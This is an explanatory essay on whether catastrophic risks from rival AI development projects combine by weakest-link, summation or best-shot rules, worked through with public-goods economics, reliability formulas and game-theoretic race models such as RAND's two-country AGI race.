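# Does one reckless AI project endanger everyone, or do the risks of rival projects add up?

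## Background: shared safety, three aggregation rules and four games

Several states and companies are building advanced AI, and some researchers think that a bad enough failure in any one programme would harm everybody, including those running the others. If so, the separate risks combine into one shared risk. Economists studied how such risks combine long before anyone applied the idea to AI, mostly using examples about dikes, diseases and city walls. They found that the way individual efforts combine strongly affects who makes an effort.

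The smallest case has two projects, each one state's or company's programme to build advanced AI. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the careful project spends a year testing its system and has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The reckless project skips the tests and has a 20% chance. A catastrophe from either would strike both. How much danger are they in together?

The overall risk might be 20%, because the danger comes from the reckless project and the careful project's year of testing does nothing about it. But the careful project's own 1% risk may add to that, for a total near 21%. Or the careful project, once it has a safe and capable AI, might be able to use it to protect everyone from whatever the reckless project releases, which would bring the risk closer to 1%. If only the first finished system matters, the risk is 1% or 20%, depending on which project finishes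 first. Each answer assumes something different about how the catastrophe would happen, and the careful project needs to know which assumption is true before it can tell whether its year of testing makes everyone safer.

The worry behind the example is common. AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course programme, says in its overview of AI governance that harmful decisions by a minority of developers, "perhaps just a single actor with good intentions", may be enough to cause a catastrophe. It also gives a reason to expect such decisions: a developer that cuts corners to deploy first stands to collect all the benefits while bearing only a small fraction of the risk it adds for the world.

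### Why safety from a shared catastrophe is a public good

Economists call a good "public" if it is non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it takes nothing away from anyone else's, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut others out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* traces these two properties to Paul Samuelson in 1954 and Richard Musgrave in 1959. If Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house, for example, he can't stop his neighbour Sally from walking home by its light, and he has just as much light when she does.

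Safety from a catastrophe that would strike everyone fits both halves of the definition. If the careful project prevents such a catastrophe, the reckless project survives too, whether or not it helped, and its survival leaves no less safety for anyone else. Nobody can therefore choose their own level of safety. People in a country want different amounts of national defence, but they all get the same amount. Similarly, the careful project may want 99% safety and be willing to pay for it, but it gets whatever level the two projects produce together.

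Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, group safety from advanced AI with other global public goods, such as a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world war. They expect companies to provide too little of it, for the standard reason that each pays the whole cost of its own safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, and so is tempted to free-ride on the safety that others pay for. But they allow that a great power may pay for a global public good whatever anyone else does, if it has so much at stake that its own share of the benefit covers the cost.

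The problem concerns harms that fall mostly on other people. Not all AI safety is public in this sense. A company whose chatbot gives customers bad advice loses those customers, so it has a commercial reason to fix the chatbot.

### Hirshleifer's island

In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, pointed out that the total amount of a public good is not always the sum of what individuals supply. Economists had long assumed that it was. His example was an imaginary island called Anarchia, which is circular and low-lying. Each landowner builds a dike along their own stretch of coast, and the sea comes in wherever the dike is lowest, so a landowner with a ten-metre dike is no safer than a neighbour with a two-metre one.

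*Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), a post on a behavioural economics blog, puts four people on the island and follows the reasoning of one of them, Andy. Suppose Andy knows that the other three will build high dikes. The island will stay dry if he builds high too. Building low would save him some work but flood the island, so he builds high. If he knows instead that one of the others will build low, the island will flood whatever he does, so he may as well save himself the work.

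Andy is looking for his *best response*, the choice that leaves him best off given what the others do. When everyone's choice is a best response to everyone else's, nobody gains by changing course alone, and the result is a *Nash equilibrium*, or equilibrium for short. Anarchia has two equilibria, one where all the dikes are high and one where all are low. An equilibrium need not be good, and people may not find the better one. Hirshleifer expected the islanders to build high, but people who play such games in laboratories usually end up with the low dike.

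Michael Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods* that an islander could build a dike around all of his own land, on the inland side as well as along the sea. In his example, two owners each hold half of a square island. Protecting the coast of one half takes two side-lengths of dike, and enclosing that half completely takes three. With 50% more dike, an owner can therefore stay dry whatever the neighbour does. Brooks concludes that Anarchia is a poor example of the weakest-link public good it made famous, and he seems to be right about the island. A good test of anything else described as a weakest link is whether the careful party can wall itself off in the same way. In the example of the two projects it can't, but only because the example assumes a catastrophe that strikes both.

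Hirshleifer's other new case is the opposite one, in which only the best single effort counts. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, give the example of research in which the largest effort achieves the breakthrough for everyone. Econ Focus' *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) uses the example of an asteroid heading for Earth, where one successful interception saves every country and a second adds nothing. Such a good is easier to supply in that a single rich country can do the job alone, but free riding is also more tempting because every other country can see that somebody else might do it.

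### The rules as formulas, and a warning about risk

A rule that turns separate contributions into one shared level is an *aggregation rule*. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the safety that each party supplies and S for the level that they all share. Then:

- under the summation rule, S = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ;
- under the weakest-link rule, S = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ);
- under the best-shot rule, S = max(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ).

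These formulas use safety, and the minimum safety corresponds to the maximum risk. If a project's risk is r = 1 − s, the careful project has s = 0.99 and r = 0.01, and the reckless one has s = 0.80 and r = 0.20. The weakest-link rule takes the lower safety, 0.80, which means a 20% risk, while the best-shot rule takes the higher safety, 0.99, which means a 1% risk. Applying the weakest-link rule's minimum to the risks instead would wrongly give 1%, the best-shot result.

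The summation rule can't simply add probabilities such as 0.99 and 0.80, because the total, 1.79, isn't a probability. Economists instead add amounts of effort, such as hours of work or metres of wall, and then ask how likely the total is to hold. One can also add the risks themselves, which is where the 21% came from. A newcomer can only help if efforts add up, because even a small effort raises the total, but can only make things worse if risks add up. Adding risks is more natural for rival AI projects, since every new project is one more place where something could go wrong.

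### Who does the work and who free-rides

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian asked who would make the effort under each rule. He was writing about computer systems, whose reliability depends on the work of many programmers and administrators, but he illustrated the rules with a city's defences. The city's safety may depend on the builders' total effort on a single wall, on the lowest point of a wall that varies in height, or on the highest of several walls.

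In his model each party i gets a value vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort xᵢ. The rule F turns the efforts into one number, and P turns that number into a probability that the system works. Each party then chooses its effort to make

P(F(x₁, x₂)) · vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

as large as possible. Effort has diminishing returns, so each party has a level at which it would stop if it were working alone, and that level depends on the ratio of its value to its cost.

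In this illustration, which is not Varian's own, the system works with probability 1 − e^(−F) and each unit of effort costs 1. Anna values a working system at 10 and Ben values it at 2. Working alone, Anna would stop adding effort when the system is 90% reliable, and Ben would stop at 50%.

Under the summation rule, Anna does all the work and Ben does none. She brings the system's reliability to 90%, which is already high enough that Ben has no reason to add to it. Varian's general result is that the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability and the others free-ride. Reliability ends up slightly below the level that would be best for the two together, about 92%, because Anna ignores Ben's benefit when she decides where to stop.

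Under the weakest-link rule, Ben, who cares less, sets the level for both. Anna gains nothing by exceeding his effort, so she matches it, and the best they can reach without an agreement is 50%, far below the joint optimum of 83%. Moving from 50% to 83% would leave Anna better off by about 2.2 and Ben worse off by about 0.4, so she could pay him to do it and still come out well ahead. Ben isn't free-riding in the usual sense, because he gets no protection from any effort Anna makes beyond his own. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding under this rule and the most under best-shot, and their experiments agreed.

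Varian treats the best-shot rule as equivalent to summation: the party with the highest ratio of value to cost does all the work. That is correct with values of 10 and 2, but not when the parties are similar. Suppose Ben's value is 8 instead of 2, and he has already made the system 87.5% reliable, the point at which he would stop. If efforts add up, Anna raises reliability to 90%, because the gain to her exceeds the cost of the small extra effort. Under best-shot, she can't add to his work and would have to do all of it again herself, at a cost of 2.3 for a gain worth 0.25, so she leaves it to him. There are therefore two equilibria, one where Anna provides and one where Ben does, and each prefers the one where the other provides.

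If the parties value the system equally but differ in how hard they find the effort, adding more of them makes the system more reliable under summation, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who finds the work very easy. It makes the system less reliable under the weakest-link rule, because the group is also more likely to include someone who finds the work very hard. If all the parties are identical, though, Varian finds that the best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule is also the social optimum, however many parties there are. The problem on Anarchia comes from differences between the islanders and from each one's doubts about the others.

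The order of moves can also raise or lower reliability. When one party moves first and the other watches, the weakest-link game loses its bad equilibria, because the first mover can build to the level that the less keen party will accept and expect the second to match it. Under summation, the first mover can shirk. If Anna values the system at 10 and Ben values it at 8, Anna can visibly do nothing and leave the work to Ben, which lowers reliability from 90% to 87.5%.

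### Rules between the extremes

Few real cases fit these rules exactly. If the land slopes, a higher dike on one stretch may do its owner some good even if the neighbour's is lower. Arce and Sandler therefore prefer less strict versions of the rules for most international problems. Under a *weaker-link* rule, the smallest contribution matters most, the second smallest matters somewhat less, and so on. Their examples are pest control and protection against computer viruses. Under a *better-shot* rule, the largest contribution matters most, followed by the second largest, and so on. Their example is polio, where the world gained from having both the Salk and the Sabin vaccine even though one alone would have provided much of the benefit.

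*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a short correction to the 1983 paper, gives a simple formula for cases between the sum and the minimum. It is a weighted sum of the contributions, ranked from smallest to largest. If every weight is 1, the result is the plain sum. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0, the result is the minimum. Weights that decrease from the smallest contribution to the largest give something in between.

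Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a smoother formula that covers the whole range:

G = (β₁g₁^ρ + β₂g₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

Here the g's are the contributions, the β's are fixed weights, and ρ determines how much the low contributors matter. If the contributions are 2 and 6 and each has a weight of one half, the formula at ρ = 1 is a plain weighted sum and gives 4. At ρ = −1 it gives 3, and as ρ falls further the result approaches 2, the minimum. At ρ = 2 it gives about 4.5, and as ρ rises further the result approaches 6, the maximum.

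Softening the weakest-link rule changes the number of equilibria. Under the strict rule, any common level is an equilibrium, from zero up to the level that the least keen party would choose for itself. Cornes and Hartley show that there is exactly one equilibrium when ρ is below 1, under fairly standard assumptions about what people want. Nobody then has to guess which equilibrium the others have in mind, but as the rule approaches the strict weakest link, the single equilibrium doesn't typically approach the best of the many. The result also requires contributions that can vary smoothly. In one of Arce and Sandler's weaker-link examples, two countries can each contribute zero, one or two units, and seven of the nine combinations are equilibria.

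### Four games

Most of the argument about rivals can be made with only two players, who each choose between *restraint* (accepting delay for the sake of safety) and *racing* (cutting safety for speed). In the public-good examples, restraint corresponds to contributing and racing to not contributing.

A player needs to know which choice is better if the rival shows restraint and which is better if the rival races. Each question has two possible answers, so there are four possible games. The table gives one player's payoffs in an example of each game. The other player's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

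| Game | Both restrain | Restrain while rival races | Race while rival restrains | Both race | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 25 | −50 | 100 | 0 | both race |
| Stag hunt | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | both restrain, or both race |
| Chicken | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | one restrains, the other races |
| Harmony game | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | both restrain |

In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each player does best by racing whatever the rival does, yet both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. The payoffs in the table come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of a radio station that costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two neighbours. Sharing the bill leaves each with 25, but each would rather the other paid for it all, so neither pays and there is no station.

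In a **stag hunt**, each player prefers restraint if the rival shows restraint and racing if the rival races. Brooks takes these payoffs from a textbook version of the weakest link, where each player gives up 1 by contributing and receives 2 only if both contribute. The obstacle is a lack of trust rather than temptation, because with these numbers a player expects to gain from contributing only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to contribute.

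**Chicken** reverses the stag hunt: each player prefers to race if the rival holds back and to hold back if the rival races. In Arce and Sandler's example, a contribution costs 2, the first one supplied is worth 3 to each player, and a second adds only 1. Each player wants someone to contribute but hopes the other will do it. If they can't settle who will, and each in effect tosses a coin, nobody contributes one time in four and both get the worst outcome.

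In a **harmony game**, restraint is best whatever the rival does. If the cost stays at 2, as in the chicken example, but the second contribution is worth 3, like the first, each player contributes without needing trust or agreement. Arce and Sandler leave this case out of their analysis because it contains no problem to solve. The two examples differ only in the value of the second contribution. That value depends on how contributions combine, so the aggregation rule does much to determine which game the players are in.

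## If one failure is enough, do the risks still add up?

In the earlier example, where the two projects had risks of 1% and 20%, two of the possible totals were 20% and about 21%. Both totals assume that a catastrophe from either project would ruin everyone. The gap between them is small, but it widens if both projects are reckless. With a 20% risk each, the same two methods give 20% and 36%. If one project then becomes careful and cuts its risk to 1%, the first total stays at 20%, while the second falls to about 21%.

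So even if one failure would be enough, it still matters whether the projects would fail separately or together. The weakest-link rule, under which only the least safe project counts, depends on the answer.

Even when one failure is enough to cause a disaster, each additional source of failure adds to the danger. Wharton Magazine's *At Risk*, an article about the research of Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School, warns that an airline with tight baggage screening "is only as strong as its weakest link", and quotes Kunreuther's remark that "it takes only one bomb to destroy an airplane". But an airline that accepts bags from five careless partners is in more danger than one that accepts bags from a single careless partner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a similar weakest-link point about AI: even responsible developers will probably disagree about what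 is safe, and the result may be "the least cautious actor determining the outcome". A catastrophe may well start that way, but the more cautious developers could still add risk of their own.

### One storm or many leaks

On Hirshleifer's island, the lowest dike determines whether everyone floods because every dike faces the same sea. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance that a storm tops one owner's dike and a 2% chance that one tops the neighbour's. Any storm that tops the higher dike also tops the lower one, so the island has a 20% chance of flooding each year, and doubling the height of the neighbour's dike would not change that chance.

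Now suppose that storms never reach the top of any dike, and that dikes fail because of leaks. One dike has a 20% chance of springing a leak and the other a 2% chance, and the leaks are independent. As before, one breach is enough to flood the island, so it stays dry only if both dikes hold. The probability of that is 0.80 × 0.98, or 78.4%. The chance of a flood is therefore 21.6%, and each new dike would add to it.

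Leaks like these are *independent failures*, meaning that learning that one dike has failed gives no information about the other. The storm produces a *common-cause failure*, in which things fail together because they share a flaw or face the same danger.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) gives a real example of a risk that rival projects share. During the Second World War, physicists in both the American and the German nuclear programmes worried that an atomic explosion might set off a chain reaction that would destroy life on Earth. The physics was the same in both countries, so if each built an equally large bomb, either both bombs could do this or neither could. If a physicist put the chance at 1%, the chance that at least one of the two bombs would end the world was also 1%, not 2%.

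In Polborn's model, every player faces the same unknown danger threshold. Each player chooses how far to go, and a catastrophe follows if anyone reaches the threshold. A project that goes as far as x has a risk of F(x), the probability that the threshold lies at or below x. If the more cautious of two projects reaches the threshold, the bolder one does too, so the total risk equals the bolder project's risk. This is the weakest-link rule, which Polborn identifies as Hirshleifer's. The result depends on the shared threshold as much as on the assumption that one failure is enough.

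Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 both assume that a disaster would ruin every firm, but they differ on whether the firms' risks add up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance their capabilities while safety advances at its own steady pace. The danger depends only on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety, so the less capable firm can race to catch up with its rival without adding any danger.

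Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead gives each lab its own hazard, the monthly rate at which it would cause a catastrophe if none has happened yet, and adds these hazards together. By Gan's arithmetic, a hazard of 1% a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 0.12, or about an 11% chance of catastrophe. Two such labs have a cumulative hazard of 0.24, or about a 21% chance. The hazards add exactly, but the probability of catastrophe slightly less than doubles because the cases in which both labs would fail count only once.

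The choice can roughly halve the total risk. In Gan's main scenario, which is an illustration and not a forecast, three labs racing at full speed run a combined 75% risk of catastrophe. If that hazard is split equally, each lab on its own carries a risk of about 37%. If the three labs faced a common threshold instead, their total risk would also be about 37%.

### Between independence and a common cause

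For any two projects A and B, the chance that at least one fails is

(A's risk) + (B's risk) − (the chance that both fail).

If two projects could never both fail, the total risk would be the sum of their risks. If the less risky project fails only when the other does, the total is at its lowest and equals the higher of the two risks. If the failures are independent, the total is in between, and it is very close to the sum when both risks are small. Two independent risks of 2% give a total of 3.96%, while two of 20% give 36%, not 40%.

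Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, use a model that covers the range from independence to complete dependence. Two firms each have the same chance of developing an unsafe technology, and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1 determines how closely their fates are linked. If each technology has a 20% chance of being unsafe, their formulas give:

| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
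|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is unsafe | 36% | 28% | 20% |
| Both are unsafe | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| B is unsafe, given that A is | 20% | 60% | 100% |

The first two rows always total 40%. Correlation makes the failures more likely to happen together without making either technology safer. This lowers the risk of ruining everyone if one failure is enough, and raises it if both are needed.

When the projects' risks differ, a low correlation between their failures can be misleading. Suppose A has a 2% risk, B has a 20% risk, and both face the same unknown threshold. The ordinary correlation coefficient between their failures is only about 0.29, because B usually fails alone. Yet A adds nothing to the total risk, since it never fails unless B does. A careful project adds to the total only if it could cause a catastrophe in circumstances where the reckless one wouldn't.

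### The five formulas

Let a be A's risk, b be B's risk, and w be the chance that A finishes first. The last two columns show what happens to the total when A cuts its risk from 20% to 2% and B doesn't change.

| Which failures suffice | How failures are related | Total risk | If B's risk is 20% | If B's risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either project's | Independent | 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) | 36% → 21.6% | 84% → 80.4% |
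| Either project's | Common threshold | max(a, b) | 20% → 20% | 80% → 80% |
| Only the winner's | Makes no difference | wa + (1 − w)b | 20% → 11% (w = ½) | 50% → 41% (w = ½) |
| Nothing less than both | Independent | ab | 4% → 0.4% | 16% → 1.6% |
| Nothing less than both | Common threshold | min(a, b) | 20% → 2% | 20% → 2% |

Engineers have long used formulas for independent failures. A *series* system, such as a string of old-fashioned Christmas lights, fails if any part fails, and its reliability is the product of its parts' reliabilities. A *parallel* system works as long as one part works. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, treats the parts as independent, which he describes as the convention in this literature. Where parts depend on each other too much, he proposes merging them into larger parts until the remaining parts are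 roughly independent. The same method could work for AI projects, with two rival companies counted as one part if their systems would share any fatal flaw.

Hausken also mentions an earlier model of his in which each part is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. In that case the product and the minimum are the same, because 1 × 0 and min(1, 0) are both 0. This may be one reason people confuse series systems with weakest links. The product and the minimum can differ only when a part's reliability is between 0 and 1.

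If catastrophe requires both projects to fail, one safe project is enough to save everyone. This is the best-shot rule. The previous section's formula for it, which takes the highest safety level, assumes a common threshold. If failures are independent, however, a second project helps even if it is no safer than the first, because two projects with a 20% risk each have only a 4% chance of both failing.

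In the winner-only case, correlation makes no difference because only one system's failure can matter. This fits a race that ends when somebody finishes and the losers never switch on their systems. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) takes this approach and assumes that a winner that raced has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Two racing countries therefore create a total risk of 15%. If each country's system independently had a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be almost 28%.

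In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model an AI race under two assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In their base case, every developer has an independent chance of causing one, so they multiply the developers' chances of staying safe. In the other case, only the winner can cause a disaster, so they average those chances, weighting each by the developer's probability of winning. They report that under both assumptions, a large enough subsidy to one developer makes the race as safe as one likes. Their later results, about which of two unequal developers to subsidise, depend on which assumption they use.

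The winner-only figures in the table are correct only if A's caution doesn't lower its chance of winning. If the delay from being cautious lowered that chance from 50% to 25%, the total risk with B's risk at 20% would fall to 15.5% instead of 11%.

### What one project's care is worth

Suppose that either project's failure is enough and that failures are independent. If A cuts its risk from a to a′, the total falls by

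(1 − a′)(1 − b) − (1 − a)(1 − b) = (a − a′)(1 − b).

When A cuts its risk, the total risk falls by the size of that cut multiplied by one minus B's risk, because A's care can only save the world if B doesn't destroy it. If B's risk is 20%, a cut of 18 percentage points by A lowers the total by 0.8 × 18, or 14.4 points. If B's risk is 80%, the same cut lowers it by 0.2 × 18, or 3.6 points.

A year of testing that cuts A's risk from 20% to 2% multiplies everyone's chance of survival by 0.98/0.80, or 1.225, whatever B does. If B's risk is 20%, the chance of survival rises from 64% to 78.4%. If B's risk is 80%, it rises by the same proportion, from 16% to 19.6%. A's care can look pointless in the second case because the total risk falls only from 84% to 80.4%.

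A's care also lowers the total risk more when B is careful. If B had already cut its own risk to 2%, A's cut would lower the total by 17.6 percentage points instead of 14.4.

Under a common threshold, cutting A's risk lowers the total only if A was the riskier project, and then only until A's risk reaches B's level. If both are at 20%, neither can lower the total alone, although together they could bring it down to 2%. A project's *marginal risk* is the amount by which its conduct raises the total, given what the others do. Here both projects have a marginal risk of zero, so adding up their marginal risks would give zero, even though together they run a 20% risk of catastrophe.

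A developer will rarely know whether failures would be independent, but its care can reduce the total risk it expects even when it is unsure. If A thinks independence and a common threshold are equally likely, and both projects start at 20%, it should estimate the total risk at 28%, halfway between 36% and 20%. If A then cuts its own risk to 2%, its estimate should fall by 7.2 points to 20.8%, halfway between 21.6% and 20%. A's care would make no difference only if A were certain that it could never fail unless B did.

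### Ten careful projects

The two rules differ most when there are many projects. Suppose ten careful projects each have a 2% risk of a failure that would ruin everyone. Under a common threshold, the total risk is 2%, the same as for one project. If failures are independent, the total is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%, nearly as much as a single reckless project would cause.

If one of the ten projects becomes reckless, with a 20% risk, the total rises from 2% to 20% under a common threshold and from 18.3% to 33.3% if failures are independent. Both increases are large, so a policy aimed at the worst offender makes sense in either case. Closing the other nine projects would help only if failures are independent. It would then lower the total from 33.3% to 20%, almost as much as making the reckless project careful.

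This calculation assumes that each new project brings a fixed risk of its own. Gan's main model instead fixes the industry's total hazard at any given pace of research, so an extra lab only divides the hazard into smaller shares. Gan does this to isolate the effect of competition on the labs' behaviour, not to estimate the danger from an extra lab. When Gan gives each lab a fixed hazard instead, the total risk rises with the number of labs in every case calculated, from one lab to five, even though each lab may devote less of its computing power to research as the field grows.

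Even under a common threshold, the number of projects can matter, because nobody knows in advance which will be reckless. This is the idea behind the *unilateralist's curse*, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* invokes. If any of several parties can act alone, the one that most underestimates the danger tends to act, and a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly underestimates it. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of being reckless, with a 20% risk, and is otherwise careful, with a 2% risk. A single project then has an average risk of 3.8%. With ten projects, the chance that at least one is reckless is 65%, and the average total risk is 13.7% under a common threshold, or about 32% if failures are independent.

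### You only die once

Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, show what the discount for a rival's risk does to people's incentives. In their main example, two airlines must each decide whether to buy a system for screening the bags they check in. An airline without the system has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 10% chance of passing a bomb on to the other airline. A bombing costs 1,000 and the system costs 185. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

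The system doesn't cover bags that arrive from the other airline, because there is no time to check them between flights. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 was in such a bag. The bag started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport.

If the other airline screens its bags, screening saves an airline an expected 200 (20% of 1,000), which is more than the 185 it costs. If the other airline doesn't, there is a 10% chance that a bomb from that airline destroys the plane anyway, so screening is worth only 0.9 × 200, or 180. Each airline therefore wants to screen only if the other does, which makes this a stag hunt. Each pays 185 if both screen and expects to lose 280 if neither does.

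The 280 is 200 from the airline's own bags plus 100 from the other airline's, minus 20 for the cases where both would have destroyed the same plane. Kunreuther and Heal assume that two bombs do no more damage than one, since a plane can only be destroyed once. So the damage from several failures doesn't add up, but the probabilities nearly do. This isn't a weakest-link rule, because the expected loss is higher than either source of danger would cause alone.

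The price of the system determines which game the airlines are in. Below 180, it is a harmony game, because buying the system is worthwhile whatever the other airline does. Between 180 and 200, it is the stag hunt. Between 200 and 280, it is a prisoner's dilemma, because neither airline would buy the system even if the other did, though both would be better off if both bought it. Above 280, both airlines are better off without it.

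More participants don't always weaken the incentive. If none of ten airlines screens its bags, screening is still worth 180.9 to each. A bomb can explode on only one plane, and the more airlines there are, the less likely a given bomb is to reach any particular one. On a computer network, though, one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same numbers, protecting one of ten unprotected computers would be worth only about 77, and protecting one of fifty would be worth about 1. Kunreuther and Heal show that the value goes to zero as the network grows. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses the same mechanism to explain why firms that run AI agents in finance would spend too little on protecting them.

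An AI catastrophe that strikes everyone is more like the virus than the bomb. If nine rivals each have an independent 20% risk of causing one, the chance that none of them does is about 13%. A tenth project that cuts its own risk from 20% to 2% lowers the overall chance of a catastrophe by only 2.4 percentage points. That is a small benefit if the project has to bear the whole burden of the 18-point cut.

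All of this assumes that a party's precautions stop only the harm that would originate with that party. According to Kunreuther and Heal, one airline, El Al, screened the bags it received from other airlines, and an airline that does this has more reason to screen when others are careless. Vaccination similarly protects people from infections that others would pass on, so it is worth more when fewer others are vaccinated. If the vaccine is cheap and the disease is serious, some people will get vaccinated even if nobody else does, while others will rely on them and go without. A project whose AI could defend it against a rival's AI would have the same kind of reason to invest in safety, and the rival would be just as tempted to leave the work to someone else.

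## The same race under each rule

An airline that buys a screening system loses only the price of the system. A project that delays for safety may also lose a race, because a rival that didn't delay becomes more likely to finish first. Whether restraint is worthwhile for a side therefore depends on both how much it gains by racing and how much danger its racing adds. The aggregation rule affects only the danger, but that is enough to make the same race a different strategic game under different rules.

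### Two countries and one prize

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two countries, with the United States and China in mind. They wrote it for RAND, an American policy research organisation. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between restraint, which means a baseline pace, and racing, which means an accelerated pace that takes resources away from reducing risk.

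One country is certain to develop AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B, the benefit of adopting a technology somebody else developed. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one races, the restrained country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c, even if the restrained country comes first. The term c covers misuse of the AGI, loss of control over it and instability between great powers.

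Suppose, using invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 30, x is 0.4 and c is 10. If both countries show restraint, each expects half of 100 plus half of 30, or 65. If only one races, it expects 72 before subtracting c and 62 after, while its restrained rival expects 58 before and 48 after. If both race, their chances are even again, and each expects 65 − 10, or 55.

Racing against a restrained rival raises a country's expected prize from 65 to 72. Racing against a racing rival raises it from 58 to 65. The competitive gain is 7 in both cases, and in general it is

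g = (0.5 − x)(A − B),

which is the improvement in the country's chance of coming first multiplied by the advantage of coming first. Whatever one country gains in this way the other loses, so if both race the gains cancel out and only the cost remains.

Subtracting 65 from every payoff makes the game easier to read. The payoff is then 0 for joint restraint, g − c for racing alone, −g − c for restraint alone, and −c for a joint race. If the rival shows restraint, racing is better only if g is greater than c. If the rival races, racing is always better, because the country bears c either way and racing avoids losing g as well. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if g > c and a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if g < c. With g = 7 and c = 10, it is a stag hunt.

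In both games a country wants to race if it believes that its rival will. Abraham and colleagues conclude from this that the countries need ways to verify each other's restraint. But the result depends on an assumption in their payoff table, that the harm from racing is c whether one country races or both do. A second racer therefore adds no harm, which is the weakest-link rule, although they don't use that name. They include the harm because they expect faster development to raise the risk for everyone, and that reason would seem to apply to a second racer too. They list the assumption among the model's limitations and say that the game would change if two racers made a catastrophe more likely than one did.

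The fixed-cost assumption also determines which games are possible. In their appendix, they consider chicken and dismiss the conditions for it as "generally unrealistic" for AGI. With their payoffs, chicken would require c to be negative, so that reckless development benefited everyone. A harmony game would require g to be negative, for instance because racing made a country less likely to come first. Both conditions look implausible, but they arise from the fixed cost. If a second racer adds danger, both games can occur with ordinary values of g and c.

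### Changing only how the harm combines

The calculation that follows is not RAND's. It keeps the prizes, the chances of winning and the joint-race cost of 10, and changes only how much of that cost a single racer causes:

- under the weakest-link rule, the first racer adds 10 and the second adds 0;
- under the summation rule, each racer adds 5;
- under the best-shot rule, the first racer adds 0, because the restrained project protects everyone, and the second adds 10.

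If h is the harm that one racer causes alone, a country gets g − h when only it races and −g − h when only its rival races. Each country still gets 0 if both hold back and −10 if both race. The table shows one country's payoffs under each rule when g is 7, with its better choice in each column in bold.

| | Weakest link: rival restrains | Weakest link: rival races | Summation: rival restrains | Summation: rival races | Best shot: rival restrains | Best shot: rival races |
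|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | **0** | −17 | 0 | −12 | 0 | **−7** |
| Race | −3 | **−10** | **2** | **−10** | **7** | −10 |

The weakest-link game is a stag hunt. The first country to race gains 7 but adds 10 of harm, while a country that joins the race gains 7 and adds no harm. Under summation, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A country always gains 7 by racing and adds 5 of harm, so both race and each ends up at −10. The best-shot game is chicken. A country can race against a restrained rival without making anyone less safe, but if its rival is already racing, it removes the last protection.

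The next table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger competitive gain.

| g | Rule | Race alone | Restrain alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Weakest link | −6 | −14 | stag hunt |
| 4 | Summation | −1 | −9 | harmony game |
| 4 | Best shot | 4 | −4 | chicken |
| 12 | Weakest link | 2 | −22 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 12 | Summation | 7 | −17 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 12 | Best shot | 12 | −12 | prisoner's dilemma |

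Reducing g from 7 to 4 solves the problem under summation, because the harm each country adds by racing now exceeds its gain. It doesn't change the game under the other two rules, but it makes restraint less risky under the weakest-link rule. A country should now restrain itself under that rule if it thinks its rival is more than 40% likely to do the same, rather than 70%. If g is 12, the prize outweighs the harm under every rule, and both countries race.

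If a rival races, restraint is never the better choice under the weakest-link rule. It is better under summation if c/2 is greater than g, and under best-shot if c is greater than g. A government that is sure its rival will race therefore can't decide what to do from the size of the danger alone. It also needs to know how much of the danger its own racing would add.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a model of AGI deployment around the first of these results. The country that deploys first wins the prize if the AGI is safe, and both countries suffer the same loss if it isn't. When a country compares leading with following, the loss appears on both sides and cancels out, so even a far worse catastrophe wouldn't make it wait. Abraham and colleagues find instead that a large enough loss makes joint restraint stable. Tan attributes the difference to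 timing, because the countries in that model choose before the race begins, while those in Tan's model are already racing.

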